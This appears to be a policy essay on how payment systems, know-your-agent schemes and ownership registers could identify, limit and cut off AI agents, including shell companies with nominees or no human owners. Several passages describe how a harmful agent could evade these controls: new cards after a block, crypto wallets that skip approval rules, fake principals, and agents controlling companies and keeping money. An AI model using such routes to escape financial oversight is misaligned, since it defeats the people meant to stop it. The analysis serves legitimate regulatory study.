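In early 2022, truck drivers and their supporters blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings to protest Covid-19 rules. The Canadian government declared an emergency on 14 February. The next day it ordered banks to stop serving anyone who took part in the blockades. The banks didn't need a court order, and the government shielded them from lawsuits. The police gave the banks names, and the banks froze about 280 accounts holding about C$8 million. The government ended the emergency on 23 February.

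It is hard to tell how much the freezes helped end the protest, because police were clearing the streets of Ottawa the same week. The freezes certainly affected people quickly. Someone with a frozen account couldn't pay the mortgage or buy fuel, and neither could a partner who shared the account but had stayed at home.

The freezes worked less well on crypto. Supporters had raised roughly 20 bitcoin for the drivers, and an Ontario court ordered that frozen too. Nunchuk, which makes wallet software, replied that it couldn't comply because it didn't hold its users' keys.

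Reviews of the government's decision have disagreed. A public inquiry found in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency, though the judge who led it reached this conclusion reluctantly. In January 2024 the Federal Court held that the declaration was unreasonable and that the freezes violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the government's appeal in January 2026, almost four years after the accounts were reopened.

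### Pornhub and adult games

On 4 December 2020 the *New York Times* published a column about videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub. Six days later Mastercard and Visa stopped their cards from working on the site. Within days, Pornhub removed every video from unverified users, around ten million and most of its videos. But the site stayed open. Much of its income came from advertising, which the first cut-off didn't affect, and subscribers could still pay in crypto. In August 2022 the card companies also suspended payments to its advertising business, after a judge refused to drop Visa from a lawsuit over the site.

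The card networks then changed their rules for all adult websites. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required acquiring banks to make sure that these sites check the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video. Mastercard, a private company, in effect set a worldwide identity rule for the industry by threatening the banks.

A similar threat affected people who had no merchant account. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, soon banned content that broke the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search overnight, including many unrelated to the complaint. It later restored the free ones while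 it looked for processors that would accept the paid ones.

Nobody wanted to take responsibility for the decision. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that it had tried to speak to Mastercard directly but had heard only from processors and banks, which cited a Mastercard rule against sales that might damage its brand. (Mastercard had used the words "brand damaging" about Backpage ten years earlier.) Game developers had a contract only with the shop, so they had nobody else to appeal to.

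### An AI agent is usually a buyer

The spam sellers were vulnerable because they needed money from thousands of ordinary people, most of whom would pay only by card. Few banks would accept such merchants, and replacing a bank could take weeks and a lot of money. Backpage's advertisers were more determined than people buying cheap pills, so the site lasted longer.

None of this is true of the developer's agent. It needs only one hosting company that will take its $200, and it doesn't need customers. Thousands of banks issue cards, and they don't consider a freelance web developer a high-risk customer. If one bank blocks the agent's card, the developer can probably add a card from another bank in a few minutes. MATCH wouldn't prevent this because it lists merchants, and the card networks have no comparable list of people barred from holding a card.

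*Priceless* contains some incidental evidence of how hard it is to keep a buyer out. The pharmacies wanted to get rid of the researchers because their purchases could lead to complaints, so they phoned new customers to confirm orders, asked for scans of driving licences, and refused cards from particular banks. The researchers responded with new names, phone numbers and internet addresses, and with cards from several issuers. Almost two thirds of their orders went through, and many of the failures probably happened because the seller had lost its bank. The checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began to demand identity documents, an advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were completed.

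The researchers had an advantage over an agent because card issuers supplied them with new cards. An agent would have to get cards through a person or a careless bank, or use stolen card details. But it would find a hosting company easier to pay than the researchers found the pharmacies, since a hosting company normally wants its customers' payments to go through.

A buyer's account is also harder to find than a seller's. Anyone can trace a seller's bank by making a test purchase, because a seller has to sell to strangers. Only the buyer's bank and the shops where it pays have its card number. Someone who wanted to block a harmful agent would first have to learn where it shops, then persuade one of those businesses, such as its hosting company, to hand over the payment details.

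The Canadian freezes are the closest precedent, as they stopped people from both spending and receiving money. They worked because the police had names that banks could match to customers. The same method would work on an agent whose principal is known, and it would cover all of the principal's accounts. But it would also stop the principal from paying rent or buying groceries, which is a heavy penalty for owning an agent that misbehaved. It would not work if nobody knew who the principal was, because the banks would have no name to match.

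An agent would also have to be cut off faster than these businesses were. The brand owners' complaints took up to a month to close an account, which was fast enough to hurt a business that planned to operate for years. Even the two days in the Backpage case would give an agent time to rent and use many servers. Only the bank that issued the card can act within seconds, because it approves each purchase.

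Payment companies might have more success putting pressure on the agent's suppliers, such as its hosting company, which would be in serious trouble without its merchant account. A card network could tell acquiring banks that hosting companies must identify their customers and shut down agents that cause harm, much as Mastercard did with adult websites. Steam's reaction suggests that most hosting companies would comply. The threat would be more convincing against a small one than against Amazon or Microsoft, for the same reason that Visa was lenient with the Chinese banks. But some small hosting companies might prefer to give up cards and take stablecoins instead, which would make them useful to an agent that somebody is trying to stop.

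The spam evidence applies fairly directly to an agent that sells things to the public. If it runs an online shop, it needs a merchant account, which some person or company has to open, and it can lose the account and the money held back in it. An agent that writes code for three clients who pay in stablecoin doesn't need a merchant account.

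## Extending customer checks to agents

The bank that issued the developer's card has verified the developer's identity, but it has no record of the agent. "Know your agent" (KYA) is a loose name for proposals to identify the agent, its permissions and the principal it acts for. Most of these proposals extend customer due diligence (CDD), so their success depends largely on how well the existing checks work for software.

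Suppose the developer wants to keep the website's costs separate from the rent money. The agent applies online for a new bank account and, once the bank has opened it, uses it to pay the website's bills.

### Who counts as the customer

Under the US identification rules, a customer is a person that opens a new account. "Person" includes companies, trusts and other bodies that the law recognises, but not software. If an agent fills in the form to open an account for its developer, the customer is therefore the developer. When someone opens an account for a small child or a club without legal personality, neither of which can be a customer, the customer is the individual who opened it. Nobody wrote this provision with AI in mind, but it also suggests that the developer is the customer.

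EU and UK rules also require banks to check people who act for a customer. If an accountant runs a client's account, the bank must verify the accountant's identity and check that the client has authorised the arrangement. The provisions refer to a person, so they probably don't cover an AI agent. US banks have no general duty to identify everyone who can sign on an account, though they may have to identify signatories when they can't verify a company in the usual ways.

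An agent can use a bank account but can't hold one. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Hui Gong of University College London expects agents to transact independently first in decentralised finance, where nobody has to open an account. At a bank, somebody has to take the agent through onboarding, screening and permissions, and accept liability for it.

### From the application form to the suspicious payment

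A US bank must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number. Congress added the identification requirement in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The UK regulations also require identification but leave most of the details to industry guidance. EU countries apply national laws based on a common directive, but a regulation that applies directly from July 2027 will require more information, including nationality and place of birth. The agent can enter all of this as well as the developer can, and the form probably has no question about whether software will run the account.

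Next the bank verifies the details. FATF's Recommendation 10 calls for reliable documents or data from independent sources, and US, EU and UK rules follow it. In September 2026 US regulators confirmed that banks may accept a mobile driving licence or another government-issued virtual ID (*FinCEN, banking agencies release FAQs on digital credentials, customer ID*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). This makes the check easier to pass for an agent with access to the developer's phone. But a genuine licence, even with a matching selfie, doesn't show that the developer decided to open this account.

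The documents may also be false. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes criminals who merged stolen identity documents with their own details. They used these "hybrid" identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition.

If the customer is a company, the bank looks for its beneficial owners. In the US, these are everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it. The UK threshold is more than 25%, as it generally is in the EU until the new regulation changes it to 25% or more. In February 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau responsible for the US rules, relaxed the check. Banks can now do it when a company first becomes a customer and needn't repeat it for every new account, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* explains. This would suit a company that wants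 a separate account for each of its thousand agents, but the thousandth account may depend on a check from years earlier. Nominees who stand in for the real owners can defeat the check whether or not the company uses agents.

The bank must also understand what the account is for. US banks use this information to build a risk profile of the customer (UNC School of Law course handout, 2026), and the EU and UK have similar requirements. The developer's stated purpose is "website costs". An agent can switch from renting servers to reselling concert tickets in an afternoon, but the bank would still have "website costs" on file.

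Of the existing customer checks, monitoring works worst for agents. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that traditional fraud models rely on human behaviour and become ineffective when agents start the payments. People sleep, hesitate over forms and rarely make forty purchases in a minute. An agent making forty legitimate purchases in a minute at 3 a.m. might be mistaken for a thief using a stolen card, while a criminal could tell an agent to space out its payments to avoid detection.

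Banks may already have to deal with a lot of agent traffic. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud detection, found that this traffic rose 450% in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*. The increase probably started from a low level.

If a principal has thousands of agents that share one account, the bank sees all their activity as one customer's and may be unable to tell which agent misbehaved. If the agents use accounts at twenty banks, each bank sees only a small part of the activity. Stephen T, an independent fraud specialist, raised these problems in a response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

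An agent's authority can also lapse without the bank noticing. For example, the developer may sell the website and forget about the agent, which still has a working login. Banks increasingly review customers when something changes. Stephen T wants a faster version for agents, in which the bank confirms, at or near the time of each payment, that nobody has revoked the agent's credentials or changed its permissions. An expiry date alone isn't enough, because the developer may withdraw the authority before then.

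If the bank becomes suspicious, it has to report. US banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them, so a single $200 payment would rarely qualify. UK banks report to the National Crime Agency. They may also need the agency's consent for larger payments, and the agency has seven working days to refuse. EU law normally requires a bank to hold a suspicious payment until it has filed its report. The developer would be the obvious subject of the report in each case, even if the agent had acted without the developer's knowledge.

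### Three ways to treat the agent

Banks could treat an agent as the customer's instrument, as an authorised signatory, or as something to register separately. The choice affects what banks know about the agent and who pays when it makes a mistake.

| Design | What the bank would hold | Who would probably pay for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's instrument | The developer's identity, account details and payment history | Usually the developer, unless the payment counts as unauthorised |
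| Authorised signatory | The same, plus the agent's credential, spending limit, permitted recipients, expiry date and a record of who authorised it | The developer for payments within the limits, and the bank for payments outside them |
| Registered agent | The same, plus an agent number, the operator, the model version and perhaps the agent's record at other firms | Unsettled: possibly the principal, the operator, or a registrar that linked the agent to the wrong person |

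Today an agent that uses the developer's login or card usually counts as a tool, like a web browser. This requires no new law, but the bank learns nothing about the agent. It is also harsh on the developer. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Because the developer gave the agent the card, the cap may not apply. Davidovic and Tourpe note that, under existing rules, it is hard to separate unauthorised use from the user's negligence when an agent hallucinates and sends money to the wrong place.

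The developer might try to recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent. Davidovic and Tourpe say product liability law doesn't fit well because an agent's behaviour may change after the sale. Lawyers cited in GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) expect courts to look first at the agent's terms of service, which are likely to place as much responsibility as possible on the user.

The signatory model is more promising. Companies already tell their banks which employees can approve payments, and up to what amount. The developer could likewise authorise the agent to spend up to $200 a month at two hosting companies until December. The bank could check every payment against these limits and monitor the agent separately from the developer. Forty payments at 3 a.m. would still deserve attention, but not because of the hour, since an agent can work at any time.

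A signed payment mandate, such as one under AP2, could record these limits. It is evidence that whoever controls a certain key authorised certain payments, but the bank still has to find out who controls the key.

Registration would help most when the bank and the agent's principal have no existing relationship. If banks used the same number to identify an agent, they could notice when it was opening accounts at many banks and warn each other. But it is hard to decide what to register. An agent consists of a model, tools, data and instructions, all of which can change. It isn't obvious that an agent remains the same agent after a switch to a newer model, or that ten copies of it should share a number.

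For an ordinary bank account, the signatory model seems the best of the three because it gives the bank limits it can enforce without first deciding what an agent is.

### The IMF note and its three layers

Under AP2, a model can choose a purchase but fixed rules approve it. Davidovic and Tourpe apply the same separation to agents' payments in general, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and a transfer may become final within seconds. They divide an agent's payment into three layers:

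1. Intent and orchestration: the agent interprets the developer's goal, compares hosting companies and proposes a payment.
2. Control and authorisation: fixed rules check the proposal against the mandate, spending limits, sanctions lists and other requirements. If it fails, they reject it or send it back to the agent.
3. Settlement: the card network, bank system or blockchain carries out the approved payment without reinterpreting it.

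Know-your-agent (KYA) requirements belong in the middle layer. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that regulators consider moving to them from know-your-customer requirements, with verifiable identities that link financial bots to legal entities. A payment firm would have to establish both which agent it was dealing with and what authority the user had given it. The note sets out a framework for discussion and doesn't propose particular rules. The views in it are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF.

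Davidovic and Tourpe want several parties along the payment chain to be able to interrupt an agent, with milder measures before a full shutdown, whereas Denton imagined a central bank controlling the emergency cut-off. A single switch could fail or give an attacker a way to block legitimate payments. Existing switches in algorithmic trading also rely on regulated intermediaries and clear lines of responsibility, which an agent that works across many platforms may not have.

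The layers limit what an agent can do through a firm that has adopted them. An agent that holds the key to an ordinary crypto wallet can skip the middle layer.

### GLEIF's chain from a company to its agent

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system of Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), which are identification codes for companies and other organisations. Its working paper of September 2026 proposes extending this system to agents. The paper is not an official GLEIF position, but GLEIF has an interest in the proposal because it would create a new use for LEIs.

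The scheme uses a chain of digital credentials, each of which a bank can verify cryptographically. One identifies the company, the next identifies an officer such as the finance director, and the last is an Agent Mandate Credential, which the officer issues to the agent. In GLEIF's example, a finance director authorises an agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount during a set period. The agent sends the whole chain to the payment firm with its instruction, so it never needs the company's banking password. The firm checks who issued each credential, whether anyone has revoked the mandate and whether the transaction falls within it.

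A credential can't contain everything that matters when a payment is made. The recipient may have been added to a sanctions list an hour ago, or the agent may already have spent its limit. The paper therefore puts fairly stable authority in the credential and leaves changing conditions to a policy engine, software that checks them before each payment. It lists five candidates to run this engine: the company's bank, the payment rail, an identity network, a payment start-up and the company itself. Banks already have the legal responsibility but have been slow to build tools for agents. A company that runs its own engine has more control, but small businesses could hardly afford to run one.

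Checking every link for revocation at every payment gets expensive when agents make thousands of small payments, so firms may store the results and reuse them for a while. During that time, an agent can keep spending after its principal has withdrawn its authority. GLEIF leaves open how old a stored result may be and who bears the loss if it is wrong.

The paper also leaves open whether an agent may pass some of its authority to another agent. Agents may create helper agents for short tasks, and a finance director can't personally issue a credential to each one. Even a valid credential doesn't prove that the software now running is the version the company approved.

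In an analysis reported by GLEIF, Thomas Hardjono of MIT counts five parties to a typical payment made by a consumer's agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment start-up and the bank. Their obligations are unclear by default. GLEIF's scheme would help show which of them authorised what, though a court or contract would still have to divide any loss. The paper considers existing law broadly adequate. Davidovic and Tourpe see more uncertainty, because liability rules assume human intent and direct causation.

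### Academic versions of KYA

Gong divides KYA into five checks. For the developer's agent, a bank would ask:

- Identity: who runs the agent, and which legal person stands behind it?
- Capability: what can it technically do, and with which model and tools?
- Authority: which accounts may it use, and how much may it spend?
- Provenance: which instruction, data and model version led to this payment?
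- Recourse: who can pause the agent, dispute its payment or put things right?

It is easy to confuse what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. For example, an agent may be able to rent a server in another country even though its developer has allowed only domestic ones. Gong also wants monitoring to continue after approval, since a new tool can change what the agent does even if its spending limit stays the same.

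Other proposals are closer to ordinary compliance work. The American Banker opinion piece *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* follows the structure of KYC, calling for agent identification, agent due diligence and ongoing agent monitoring. A 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, which GLEIF discusses, focuses on delegation. It separates proof of identity from permission to act, and adds records that others can inspect afterwards.

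Researchers disagree about how much an agent needs its own identity. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would give agents identities and credentials separate from their users'. Several contributors to GLEIF's paper think tracking each agent's rights and actions is more practical, at least for now. Early experience with agent registers supports their view. Gong cites two studies of registers built on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. One found that many registrations were placeholders, and the other found much more registration than real activity. A bank would learn little about an agent from an unchecked entry that anyone could create.

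### What regulators have said so far

Binding rules on customer identification still apply to people and legal entities, and none of the official documents described here creates a separate duty to identify an agent. Most of these documents are proposals or warnings, and several are about banks' own use of AI rather than customers' agents.

FATF (2025) approved its study of AI and deepfakes in October 2025 to alert governments and companies to new risks. The study doesn't change FATF's standards. According to Business Standard, the study warns that agents could help launderers operate millions of mule accounts, which pass on criminal money for somebody else.

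In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule on how financial firms set up and run their anti-money-laundering programmes, which would separate faults in a programme's design from failures to carry it out. The rule might treat monitoring that can't handle agents at all as a design fault, and ignoring an alert about an agent as a failure to carry out the programme, though this is only an inference. The September answers on digital driving licences, by contrast, explain a duty that US banks already have.

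In the same month as FinCEN's proposal, three US banking regulators left agentic AI out of their revised guidance on the risks of models that banks use. Middesk, which sells compliance software, wrote in its post *How FinCEN Is Pushing Banks to Use AI in AML* that the regulators considered the technology too new and fast-changing.

The FSB's consultation sets out twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI, though the FSB can't make binding rules. Stephen T objects that the draft largely treats agents as the bank's tools and neglects outside agents that act for customers or merchants. He also wants banks to rehearse shutting down an agent, along with any helper agents that still hold valid credentials. He cites a survey of 230 US banking professionals in which about a third named the shutdown of AI models as the AI risk their institution was least prepared for.

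The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has been drafting technical standards. A news item on the AMLP Forum page for *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering* mentions a 9 September hearing on how firms should report suspicions. It isn't clear whether the final standards will deal with agents. In February 2026, an industry consortium that includes Visa Europe and Google Payments proposed that the planned EU digital wallets for businesses should also cover agents.

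In June 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a study of emerging technology with scenarios on personalised AI, synthetic identities and programmable finance. Mondaq notes that the study is neither guidance nor a prediction. GLEIF cites a report by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, on the need to identify who controls an agent and who is accountable for it. Singapore has gone further with a governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, which advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools and data and to decide when a human must approve an action. The framework is guidance on using agents responsibly and doesn't make an agent a bank customer.

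### A verified agent with an invented principal

An agent can pass every KYA credential check even if the person behind it doesn't exist. Suppose a criminal opens a bank account with one of the hybrid identities that FATF describes, then registers an agent under that name and signs a mandate for it. The agent is genuine, the signature matches and the payment is within the limit. Stephen T describes this as moving KYC evasion "up one layer".

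GLEIF's chain has a similar weakness. It can show that an officer of a registered company authorised an agent. The company's LEI record lists any parent companies it has reported, but doesn't name the people who own it. The officer may be a nominee, and the company may do no real business. The scheme is also less useful for agents that work for private individuals, since LEIs are for organisations.

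Fraud is still possible when an agent has a real principal. Stephen T expects fraudsters to trick people into giving an agent far too much authority, much as they now trick people into making payments. The developer might think the mandate covers one server when it allows transfers to anyone. Every record would then correctly name the developer, who is the victim. Human approval might not help much, because a criminal can send a reviewer so many harmless requests that the reviewer starts to approve them without checking.

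Supporters of KYA can reply that it was never meant to replace checks on the principal. A bank that has carried out full CDD could issue the agent's credential or confirm the link between agent and principal. That would be much better than letting anyone register an agent under any name. But other firms would depend on that bank's work, and a criminal would look for the bank with the weakest checks.

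KYA is therefore more useful for stopping an agent than for finding the human behind it. If a criminal has registered fifty agents under a false name, a payment firm can block all fifty as soon as it discovers the fraud, without knowing the criminal's real name. The criminal can register another fifty under a new name, but only after passing a bank's identity checks with that name.

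## Companies and nominees between an agent and a person

A criminal who needs a name for another fifty agents can use a company instead of inventing a person. A company is a legal person, so it can open a bank account, own property and sign contracts. A shell company is one with no real business of its own. Most shell companies are legal, and many only hold shares in other companies. According to *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, a customer can often set one up online within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

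Corporate service providers are firms that set up companies for clients. They file the papers, pay the government fee and often supply a nominee, who is named as a director or shareholder while somebody else makes the decisions. Using nominees is legal in many places, but if nobody has recorded who makes the decisions, an investigator who traces a payment to the company can't trace it any further.

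### What a bank can learn about company A

Suppose an agent pays its bills from a bank account that belongs to company A. Company B owns all the shares in A, and A's only director is a nominee. A man called Martin owns B and started the agent.

If Martin fills in the bank's forms honestly, the bank can follow the chain. It looks up A, finds B, asks who owns B and checks Martin's passport. The nominee makes little difference because the bank also knows about Martin.

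If Martin wants to stay hidden, he can have A declare that the nominee owns B. A US bank must verify the identity of whoever the company names as its owner, but it can normally take the company's word that this person is the owner unless it has reason to doubt it. The nominee has a genuine passport, so he or she passes the identity check.

| The bank's question | What it can check | What may stay hidden |
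|---|---|---|
| Does company A exist? | The company register | Whether A does any business |
| Who directs A? | The nominee's name and passport | Who gives the nominee instructions |
| Who owns A? | A's records, which name company B | Whether B holds the shares for somebody else |
| Who owns B? | B's own documents, and an ownership register if the bank has access to one | A private agreement between the nominee and Martin |
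| Who sends the payments? | The login, the device and its rough location | Whether the nominee, Martin or the agent is using the login |

Martin may not even have to lie. Under current German law, a person who holds shares through another company generally counts as a beneficial owner only if they control that company. If Martin owns 40% of B, and B owns 70% of A, he wouldn't normally count as a beneficial owner of A, because 40% doesn't give him control of B. The EU regulation due in July 2027 will instead require multiplying the stakes along the chain, as Legal 500's *Changes To The Transparency Register In Germany Effective July 2027* (2026) explains. Martin's 40% of 70% is 28% of A, above the new 25% threshold.

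Martin could avoid this by bringing in friends, since five shareholders with 20% each would all stay below the threshold. The rules also cover control by other means, but since July 2026 Malta has made the company itself responsible for finding it, which in this example means Martin would have to identify himself. Mondaq's *Malta's Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026* lists places to look, such as shareholders' agreements and family arrangements. Grant Thornton's *Changes To Malta's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Framework* adds that the company's filings must now disclose any nominee shareholders.

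If a company in Germany can't find any beneficial owner, it registers its senior managers instead. For company A, that means the nominee. From 2027, the company will also have to explain why it found no beneficial owner.

### An experiment by e-mail

Martin bought his companies from someone, and the seller of a company is often in the best position to ask who the buyer is. Findley and colleagues tested how often sellers ask. In 2010 and 2011, they and their assistants posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 e-mails to 3,773 service providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company for common reasons such as tax, liability and confidentiality, and nearly all versions of the e-mail included a question about which identity documents the provider required.

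The researchers assigned different versions of the e-mail at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he came from a country such as Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Another version offered extra money for confidentiality.

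Of the providers that replied, 22% wanted no identity documents at all. Altogether 48% failed to ask for proper ones, meaning a certified copy of a passport or something similar. These are some of the results for the international sample, which includes only a few American firms:

| Version of the e-mail | Number sent | Required no documents | Required certified documents | Didn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
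| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

(The remaining providers refused or accepted weaker identification.)

The corruption e-mails were highly suspicious, but they made no real difference to the chance of getting an anonymous company, while the terrorism e-mails reduced it. When offered money, fewer providers asked for certified documents, but fewer were willing to skip documents altogether. The second difference could be due to chance. The researchers' conclusion that providers can be bribed seems a bit strong on this evidence.

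Surprisingly, providers in tax havens were less willing to offer anonymous companies than those in rich or developing countries. On average, a customer would have to write to about 25 providers in tax havens to get one offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. American incorporation firms were more willing than those of any other country except Kenya. In a separate American sample of 1,722 providers, only 10 asked for certified documents, and 41.5% of those that replied asked for no documents. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) also found firms in rich countries less compliant in *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed article by largely the same team.

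A likely explanation is that rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to regulate their service providers without doing the same at home. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with a database of national laws. Providers were more compliant where the laws were stricter, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries.

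Many providers didn't reply, but most of them probably weren't turning away risky customers. To check, the researchers sent them a harmless question from a new address, asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too.

The experiment may significantly overstate how easily people can get these companies. The researchers stopped once they had an answer about documents, because signing papers in a false name would have been a crime, and some providers might have asked for identification later.

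A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. Offers without documents rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The lists of providers differed between rounds, so the decline may not be real. But governments had tightened their ownership rules in between, and it is hard to see any benefit in these figures.

A shell company isn't much use for card payments or bank transfers until it has an account. For *Banking bad* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up 12 real shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them. The banks hardly distinguished between risky and harmless companies, although the terrorism risk did lead to more refusals. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies that asked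 for documents didn't specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner. A nominee's passport might therefore have been enough.

An AI agent could have run most of this experiment by itself. The consultants existed only as e-mail accounts. They hid their location behind proxy servers and said they travelled too much to communicate any other way. The researchers added spelling mistakes to some e-mails to make them more convincing. A language model can write such e-mails in any major language, answer follow-up questions, and send another hundred if the first dozen fail. The fee is a bigger obstacle, because a payment from a bank account would be traceable to the account holder. The certified passport copy is probably the biggest, because the agent would have to forge it or find a person willing to supply one.

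### Ownership registers in late 2026

Even if the seller didn't ask who Martin was, a government register might still have his name. The United States had started to build one. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that courts blocked the requirement for a time, and that FinCEN exempted all American companies in March 2025. That left about 20,000 foreign companies still required to report, or roughly one in 1,600 of the original number.

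A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement burdensome for law-abiding owners and claimed that dropping it wouldn't compromise national security.

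If A and B are Delaware companies, then, they don't have to report Martin to FinCEN. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. Banks must still check who owns the companies they serve, and for most American companies this is now the main federal check. The law requires FinCEN to revise the rule for banks as well.

The EU still has beneficial ownership registers, but it has closed them to the general public. In November 2022 its Court of Justice struck down unrestricted public access. According to Mondaq's *The Landmark CJEU Beneficial Ownership Cases "C-37/20 And C-601/20"*, the court reasoned that the information reveals a good deal about people's wealth and could expose them to fraud, blackmail or kidnapping. In September 2026 the court applied similar reasoning to a Latvian law that put shareholders' details online.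 Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case* notes that this judgment does not affect the powers of authorities and banks.

New EU rules, which member states had to implement by 10 July 2026, give three groups access to the beneficial ownership registers. Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* lists them as public authorities, firms with anti-money-laundering duties (such as banks), and people with a legitimate interest. The last group includes journalists and anyone likely to do business with the company, if they want the information to help prevent money laundering.

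A hosting company could therefore look up who owns company A before renting it a server, but it probably wouldn't bother. An agent with a card can rent the server in a minute, while in Ireland anyone applying to see who owns a company needs a certificate, which the registrar will have up to 12 working days to decide on, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*.

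Some registers have had more basic problems. Italy's highest administrative court suspended the country's register in 2024 over doubts about its legality. Rules that took effect in January 2026 restrict access, as A&O Shearman's *Beneficial Ownership Register* (2026) explains. Britain's register is open to everyone, but for years nobody checked the entries, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues found one for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain has since begun to verify the identities of directors and declared owners. These checks should keep out invented people, but a real person acting as a nominee can still pass them with a passport.

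### A company with no people in it

All these checks assume that there is a person like Martin to find. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law doesn't require one. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose founders can set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

Suppose Martin sets up an LLC and writes into the agreement that the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides. He transfers some money to it, then resigns as its only member. The LLC would still exist, with a bank balance and only the software in charge. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible* (Bayern, 2019) describes the result as giving software the basic capabilities of a legal person, such as owning property and making contracts. The software would have these capabilities without becoming a legal person itself.

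One difficulty is that many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a while, often 90 days. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this in some states. Where it can't, two LLCs could own each other, so that each has a non-human member. Circular ownership is an old trick, but in Bayern's version no person remains to sign the contracts and manage the accounts. In a typical case someone still does, and investigators can treat that person as the owner.

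LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, took this as a warning. A company gives an algorithm an identity, so it can trade and grow rich without anyone noticing that it isn't human. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller helps most. He also doubted that governments could prevent them, because software can lawfully control most types of company, governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move if one jurisdiction bans the practice. The e-mail experiment supports the second reason, at least for the United States.

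In a newspaper article the same year, LoPucki (2018) wrote that legal scholars agreed anyone could legally put an algorithm in control of a company. This was probably an overstatement, because Bayern was still answering critics a year later. The critics expected courts to find some way to stop the practice, perhaps because it departs too far from legal experience or because judges would fear robots taking over. Bayern rejects this prediction. No court seems to have ruled on such a case, so it is difficult to say who is right.

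Having software act for such a company also raises a legal problem. Companies usually act through legal agents, such as directors and employees, and Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that American agency law requires both principal and agent to be persons. Software on its own isn't a person. Some of the company's contracts might therefore be open to challenge, but a supplier who has already been paid has little reason to challenge them.

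Banks may be a bigger obstacle than courts. When a US bank asks who controls the company, a memberless LLC has nobody to name. It would have to lie, hire a nominee or do without a bank. Doing without a bank is realistic for a company that holds crypto. People behind some crypto-holding AI personas have already looked for legal vehicles.

### Knobel's humanless companies

Andres Knobel leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. In the network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), he distinguishes cases where a person uses AI to fake documents or register companies in bulk from cases where AI actually controls the company. The first cases are much like existing fraud with nominees and ready-made companies. In the second, a founder who only paid for the AI may have no influence on what the company does.

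Knobel's first suggestion was to count anyone who benefits from a company as a beneficial owner, as Colombia already does. This makes sense as long as people use AI to get rich, because they will want the money at some point. It wouldn't help identify anyone behind an agent that keeps the money for itself.

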